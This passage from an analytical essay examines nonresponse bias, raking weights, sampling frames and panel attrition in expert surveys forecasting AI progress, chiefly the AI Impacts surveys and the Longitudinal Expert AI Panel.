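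The check also applies to the 2023 survey. In 2024, the response rate fell from 15% to 10%, and the median answer to the general extinction question rose from 5% to 10%. Researchers may have become more worried, but AI Impacts would need to repeat the comparison to rule out a change in who took part.

Grace and her colleagues give no equivalent comparison for HLMI dates, but they report that only 7.6% of respondents had given a great deal of thought to when HLMI will arrive. If these respondents expected it 15 years sooner than everyone else, removing all of them would move the average date by about 0.076 × 15, or 1.1 years, so such a small group can't explain the 2047 date.

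Milder interest among the other 92% could matter more. If half the people on the list expect HLMI 30 years sooner than the other half and are 1.3 times as likely to answer, they make up 56.5% of respondents, and the average date comes out two years too early. If they are twice as likely, it comes out five years too early. Even that is much less than the 17-year gap between results from the two ways of asking the HLMI question, so wording is probably a bigger concern for the 2047 date than nonresponse.

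Comparing venues gives some further reassurance about dates. When AI Impacts went from two venues to six in 2023, it could check whether the original two gave different answers. Their 50% date for HLMI differed from that of the new ones by about three months, so the wider list doesn't explain why the forecast moved 13 years earlier. (For full automation of labour, the difference was about six years.)

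Grace accepts that nonresponse bias is hard to eliminate, and suggests paying some researchers much more than $50 to see whether their answers differ. AI Impacts has already run something close to this test. In 2023, it first offered $50 to one group of about 1,000 people and nothing to another. The paid group responded at a substantially higher rate, so AI Impacts extended the offer to everyone. An easy first step would be to compare the dates forecast for HLMI by people who answered without being offered payment and by those who answered only after being offered it.

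## Correcting a recruited panel by reweighting

AI Impacts knows that industry researchers and highly cited authors were less likely than others to answer its survey, but it still counts every respondent equally when calculating its published dates. The organisers of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) adjust for such gaps by weighting each expert so that the panel resembles the list of people they invited.

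These weights are meant to make LEAP a better poll. Unlike Cooke's weights, they don't depend on how well anyone forecasts, so they could make LEAP's forecasts worse if they reduce the influence of the best forecasters.

### Whom LEAP invited

Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, say they wanted the prominent experts whom policymakers would be most likely to consult. They built their sampling frame from four groups:

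- computer scientists, mainly the 200 most-cited AI authors, 100 highly cited authors at earlier stages of their careers, and lead authors of the best-reviewed papers at two machine-learning conferences
- economists, including the most-cited authors on AI, technology and growth, and members of a standing panel of leading American economists
- industry staff, either credited with work on a leading AI model or employed as engineers at AI companies that had raised at least $500 million
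- policy researchers, up to five picked at random from each of 62 think tanks or programmes within them.

The organisers also sorted most people on TIME magazine's 2023 and 2024 lists of influential people in AI into these groups. This initial frame had 1,773 names. To get enough participants, they later added more people from many of the same sources, along with computer science professors and people who had attended events on the economics of AI. The full frame had 4,013 names.

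| Group | Initial frame | Full frame | Participants | Participants as share of full frame | Final count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 454 | 719 | 61 | 8.5% | 76 |
| Economics | 391 | 773 | 66 | 8.5% | 68 |
| Industry | 561 | 1,640 | 57 | 3.5% | 76 |
| Policy | 367 | 881 | 96 | 10.9% | 119 |
| Total | 1,773 | 4,013 | 280 | 7.0% | 339 |

Both the 280 participants and the 339 in the final count are experts who completed at least one survey. Murphy and colleagues sort the 280 by the source that supplied their names and the 339 by their current job, so a much-cited academic who now works at an AI lab is counted under computer science in the first total and under industry in the second. This regrouping can't explain why the second total is higher by 59.

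The extra 59 participants probably came from referrals, although Murphy and colleagues don't say so. Invited experts could recommend others, which led to another 172 invitations. If all 59 came from this group, 34% of those invited through referrals took part, which is plausible for people recommended by colleagues. Counting referrals among both invitees and participants gives a response rate of 339/4,185, or 8.1%, instead of 7.0%.

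(The referral form asked for two people the expert expected to agree with and two she expected to disagree with, a sensible precaution against a panel of like-minded colleagues.)

LEAP's response rate of 7% or 8% is a little below the 10% that AI Impacts got in 2024, but LEAP involves much more work. Experts are expected to complete a survey every month for at least three years, and the median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys. Experts get $2,000 for a full year. Of the 67 superforecasters invited, 60 took part for half that amount. The offer evidently appeals to people who like forecasting, so the experts who accepted it may also be unusually keen on forecasting.

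### How raking works

The organisers adjust the panel by raking, which Murphy and colleagues describe as the standard approach in public polling. The analyst takes one trait, such as gender, and scales everyone's weight so that the weighted panel matches the frame on that trait. She then does the same for each of the other traits. Each adjustment usually disturbs the earlier matches a little, so she repeats the cycle until the weights stop changing.

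A hypothetical panel has 100 experts. Eight work at top AI labs, and 28 have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its money and effort and has put a lot of both into risks from AI. Four people belong to both groups. In the sampling frame, 18% work at top labs and 14% have ties to effective altruism.

The analyst first adjusts for ties to effective altruism, multiplying the weight of everyone with ties by 14/28 and the weight of everyone else by 86/72. Lab staff now carry only 6.8% of the total weight, so she multiplies their weights by 18/6.8 and everyone else's by 82/93.2. That fixes the lab share but pushes the share with ties back up to 15.9%, so she repeats both adjustments. After a few more rounds, both shares match their targets.

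| | People | Total weight after first step | After second step | At the end | Final weight per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab staff with ties | 4 | 2.0 | 5.3 | 4.8 | 1.19 |
| Lab staff without ties | 4 | 4.8 | 12.7 | 13.2 | 3.31 |
| Others with ties | 24 | 12.0 | 10.6 | 9.2 | 0.39 |
| Others without ties | 68 | 81.2 | 71.4 | 72.8 | 1.07 |

With two traits, the analyst could skip raking and match the four combinations directly if she knew how common each was in the frame. LEAP matches on eight traits: years of experience, age, gender, continent, education, ties to effective altruism, employment at a top lab and field of expertise. Their categories make 6,144 possible combinations, most of which would contain nobody, whereas raking needs only the totals for each trait.

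However, raking does not match combinations of characteristics to the frame. In the example, people with ties end up with 4.8/18, or about 27%, of the lab staff's weight. The totals would match just as well if the true figure in the frame were 5% or 60%.

### What the weights had to correct

LEAP's first wave of respondents resembled the initial frame in most ways, with two large exceptions.

| | Frame | Respondents | Respondents after weighting |
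|---|---|---|---|
| Tied to effective altruism | 14% | 28% | 12% |
| Employed at a top AI lab | 18% | 8% | 16% |
| Living in North America | 60% | 67% | 62% |
| Holding a postgraduate degree | 75% | 77% | 79% |
| Average experience | 14 years | 12 years | 13 years |

These shares imply that people with ties to effective altruism were about 2.4 times as likely to take part as everyone else, and that staff at top labs were 0.4 times as likely. The first ratio is larger than the ratio of about two that made the Facebook vaccination survey unreliable.

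Murphy and colleagues define ties to effective altruism broadly, counting anyone who works on AI safety or whose employer has ever had funding from the movement. Many of the 28% may therefore not think of themselves as effective altruists. People with such ties may have been keener to join because they already follow this kind of forecasting. Open Philanthropy helped to pay for LEAP and also funded the organisers of the AI Impacts surveys.

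The weighted panel still doesn't match the frame exactly, and on postgraduate degrees it is slightly further from the frame than it was before weighting. Raking normally removes such differences if it is run to convergence. Missing data or a cap on the largest weights might explain them, but they are too small to matter much.

The organisers set one target themselves instead of taking it from the frame. They give each of the four fields a quarter of the total weight, although industry supplied about a third of the names in the initial frame. This is a reasonable way to stop one field from dominating, but an "expert median" from LEAP therefore describes a population with as many economists as computer scientists.

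### Why the results hardly moved

Murphy and colleagues compared the weighted and unweighted medians for every forecast in the first three waves. They divided each change by the standard deviation of the experts' answers so that they could compare questions about dollars with questions about percentages. The typical change was zero, and in each wave the middle half of the changes lay between −0.09 and 0.01 standard deviations. They conclude that reweighting leaves their headline results unchanged, and report the same when they looked at effective altruism in particular.

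It would be easy to read this as proof that people tied to effective altruism forecast like everyone else, but the arithmetic doesn't support that. Let s be a group's share of the frame, s′ its share of the panel, m₁ the group's mean forecast and m₀ everyone else's. The panel's mean minus the frame's mean is

[s′m₁ + (1 − s′)m₀] − [sm₁ + (1 − s)m₀] = (s′ − s)(m₁ − m₀),

which is the group's excess share times its difference in opinion. Say that people with ties expect some AI milestone in 2040 on average and everyone else expects it in 2050. The error is then

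(0.28 − 0.14) × (2040 − 2050) = −1.4 years.

The panel's mean date is about 2047 and the sampling frame's is nearly 2049. The two groups' forecasts differ by ten years, and one group makes up twice as large a share of the panel as of the frame, but this shifts the mean by less than a year and a half.

The same formula also gives the difference between the groups from the change in the mean. If correcting a 14-point excess moves a mean by 0.1 standard deviations, the groups differ by 0.1/0.14, or about 0.7 standard deviations. If experts' dates had a standard deviation of 40 years, that gap would be 28 years. So we should expect reweighting to make only small changes, even when the over-represented group has quite unusual views.

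Two corrections can also cancel out. Lab staff were ten points short. If they expected the milestone 14 years earlier than everyone else, their absence would make the panel's date 1.4 years too late, which is exactly enough to hide the error from effective altruism. (This ignores any overlap between the groups.)

Medians make the results look even steadier because so many people answer in round numbers. A few extreme answers also inflate the standard deviation, which makes any change in the median look smaller relative to it.

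Some forecasts did change. One in the second wave, on AI in science, fell by 0.38 standard deviations. The standard error of a median from 300 bell-shaped answers is about 0.07 standard deviations. The largest changes are therefore small compared with the disagreement among experts, but not compared with the survey's sampling error.

There is better evidence that the balance between fields matters little. *Introducing LEAP* compared every pair of fields on every suitable question, and 32 of the 408 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference. Chance alone would produce about 20. With about 70 people in each field, a difference has to reach roughly a third of a standard deviation to be significant, so the comparisons could have missed moderate differences. But the forecasts of economists and AI company staff clearly aren't far apart, and giving each field a quarter of the weight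 probably does little harm.

These tests cover only the first three waves, on AI's progress, its use in science and its adoption. Ties to effective altruism seem more likely to matter for questions about catastrophe. The mix of respondents in Müller and Bostrom's poll also affected the risk estimates more than the dates. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gives a 10% chance that, if AI progress is rapid, an AI-related catastrophe will kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100.

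If people with ties averaged 25% on that question and everyone else averaged 10%, the unweighted mean would be 14.2% and the mean for the frame would be 12.1%. Weighting removes this kind of error, but the stability of the first three waves is not evidence that the error would be negligible.

### Differences inside each group

Everything so far assumes that the people who joined LEAP think like similar people who didn't. Weights can make a group that is 28% of the panel count as 14%, but the analyst still can't learn from them what the missing people would have said.

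If a share r of some group takes part, the participants' mean differs from the whole group's mean by

(1 − r) × (participants' mean − non-participants' mean).

With r at 7%, nearly all of the difference between those who joined and those who declined remains as error in the weighted result. If those who joined expect the milestone five years earlier than those who declined in every group, however finely the analyst divides the groups, the weighted date is 0.93 × 5, or about 4.7 years, too early. Reweighting removes none of this error, which is more than three times the error from effective altruism in the earlier example.

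The large correction for effective altruism is a reason to suspect that some bias remains after weighting. If an interest in the long-term effects of AI made people with ties to the movement more willing to join, it probably did the same among people without ties. An economist who agrees to spend 44 minutes a month forecasting AI may well take the subject more seriously than one who ignores the invitation, even if the two match in age, experience, continent and education. Weighting didn't fix this problem in the Household Pulse survey either.

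LEAP's public sample is an even clearer case. Its 1,400 members come largely from people who had worked hard on the institute's earlier projects, some of which took several weeks. The organisers recruited extra Republicans over 50 and extra people with no more than a high-school education, which is better than giving very large weights to the few they had. They then raked the sample to match the American population on age, gender, race, income, education and party, but it still has too few people who would be unwilling to spend several weeks on a forecasting project.

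Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that the traits they use may not capture all the variation in opinion. They could test how much this matters by choosing 200 people at random from those who declined LEAP's monthly surveys, and offering each a good fee to answer one question that LEAP's experts had already answered. With a standard deviation of 20 years, the mean of 80 dates would have a standard error of 2.2 years, so even 80 replies would be enough to detect a large difference from the panel. Those 80 people would also be self-selected, but from the group that had declined the monthly surveys.

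Reweighting also doesn't help when readers misunderstand what an answer measures, because counting the answer 1.2 times instead of once doesn't change what it measures. The outside criticism in the comments on *Introducing LEAP* and in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* is about the scenario question rather than the sample. The institute first reported the answers to that question as probabilities.

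### A few people with large weights

Lab staff present a different problem. If 8% of the 339 experts work at top labs, about 27 people must represent 18% of the frame, so each gets, on average, about 2.5 times the weight of an expert from elsewhere.

Large weights make a result noisier. In the raking example, the four lab staff without ties had a weight of 3.31 each. If one of them changed her date from 2035 to 2075, the mean of the whole panel would move by

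40 × 3.31/100 = 1.3 years,

almost as much as the entire correction for effective altruism. LEAP has more than three times as many people, so one person matters less there. The usual way to measure the loss is to divide the square of the summed weights by the sum of the squared weights. For the example this gives 76, so the weighted panel of 100 is about as precise as an unweighted panel of 76. That would be a fair price if the eight lab staff were typical of their colleagues.

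Reweighting may not make the panel representative. The organisers could invite only people whose names and contact details were public, and they had no contact details for three of the ten best-funded AI companies on their list. Staff with the most sensitive jobs may also be the least free to join. Murphy and colleagues mention that several panelists skip questions because they have inside information. This is proper when there are prizes for accuracy, but it means that on some questions the best-informed people give no forecast, and reweighting gives their share of the weight to colleagues who know less.

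### A frame of prominent people

Even a perfect correction would only make the panel match the sampling frame, a list of people the organisers chose for their prominence. The computer scientists they took from citation records had a median of more than 130,000 citations, where records were available. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge this, and use "representative" only to mean that the panel matches their list on the traits they measured.

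The frame's 454 prominent computer scientists are close to the right population for a minister who wants to know what the experts she might call would say, but not for a claim about what AI researchers think. If the whole field had 20,000 researchers, the frame would leave out about 98% of them. If the prominent researchers expected a milestone three years later than the rest, the panel's date would be about 2.9 years (0.98 × 3) later than the field's, whatever weights the panel used.

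Nobody knows whether such a gap exists, or which direction it would go in, because the groups that AI Impacts compared by citations were too small to settle the question.

### Who stays on the panel

A panel that meets every month also loses members. Murphy and colleagues report that the number of experts who completed a survey fell by 23% from the first wave to the second and by 4% from the second to the third. Between the second and third waves, policy researchers had the highest dropout rate (7.2%) and economists the lowest (1.7%).

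The published counts are slightly inconsistent. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts answered the second survey. If that was 23% fewer than answered the first, then about 360 answered the first, which is more than the 339 who completed any of the three surveys. One of the figures probably includes people whom another leaves out.

Losses from the panel after the first wave seem moderate. The Forecasting Research Institute matched 264 experts and superforecasters between that wave and the eighth, about nine months later. At most 399 could have completed the first wave, so the matched group is at least 66% of those who did. The institute's posts on the next two waves, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* and *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, give median forecasts but not the number of respondents.

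Dropout can create an apparent trend in a panel's forecasts even when no expert changes their mind. Suppose 50 experts expect a milestone in 2040 and 50 expect it in 2060. If five of the first group and 15 of the second drop out over a year, the mean date moves from 2050 to 2048.75. Recalculating the weights for each wave prevents this only if the people who left differ from those who stayed on one of the eight traits.

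A panel can separate changes of opinion from changes in membership by following the same people, which the AI Impacts surveys mostly can't do. In its first and eighth waves, LEAP asked how large AI's impact would be by 2040 on a scale where credit cards score 7 and the rise of humans scores 10. Among experts who answered both times, the average forecast rose from 7.86 to 8.06. Departures can't have caused that rise, since both averages come from the same people. But the rise describes only the experts who stayed for nine months, and those who left may have done so because they had become less interested in AI.
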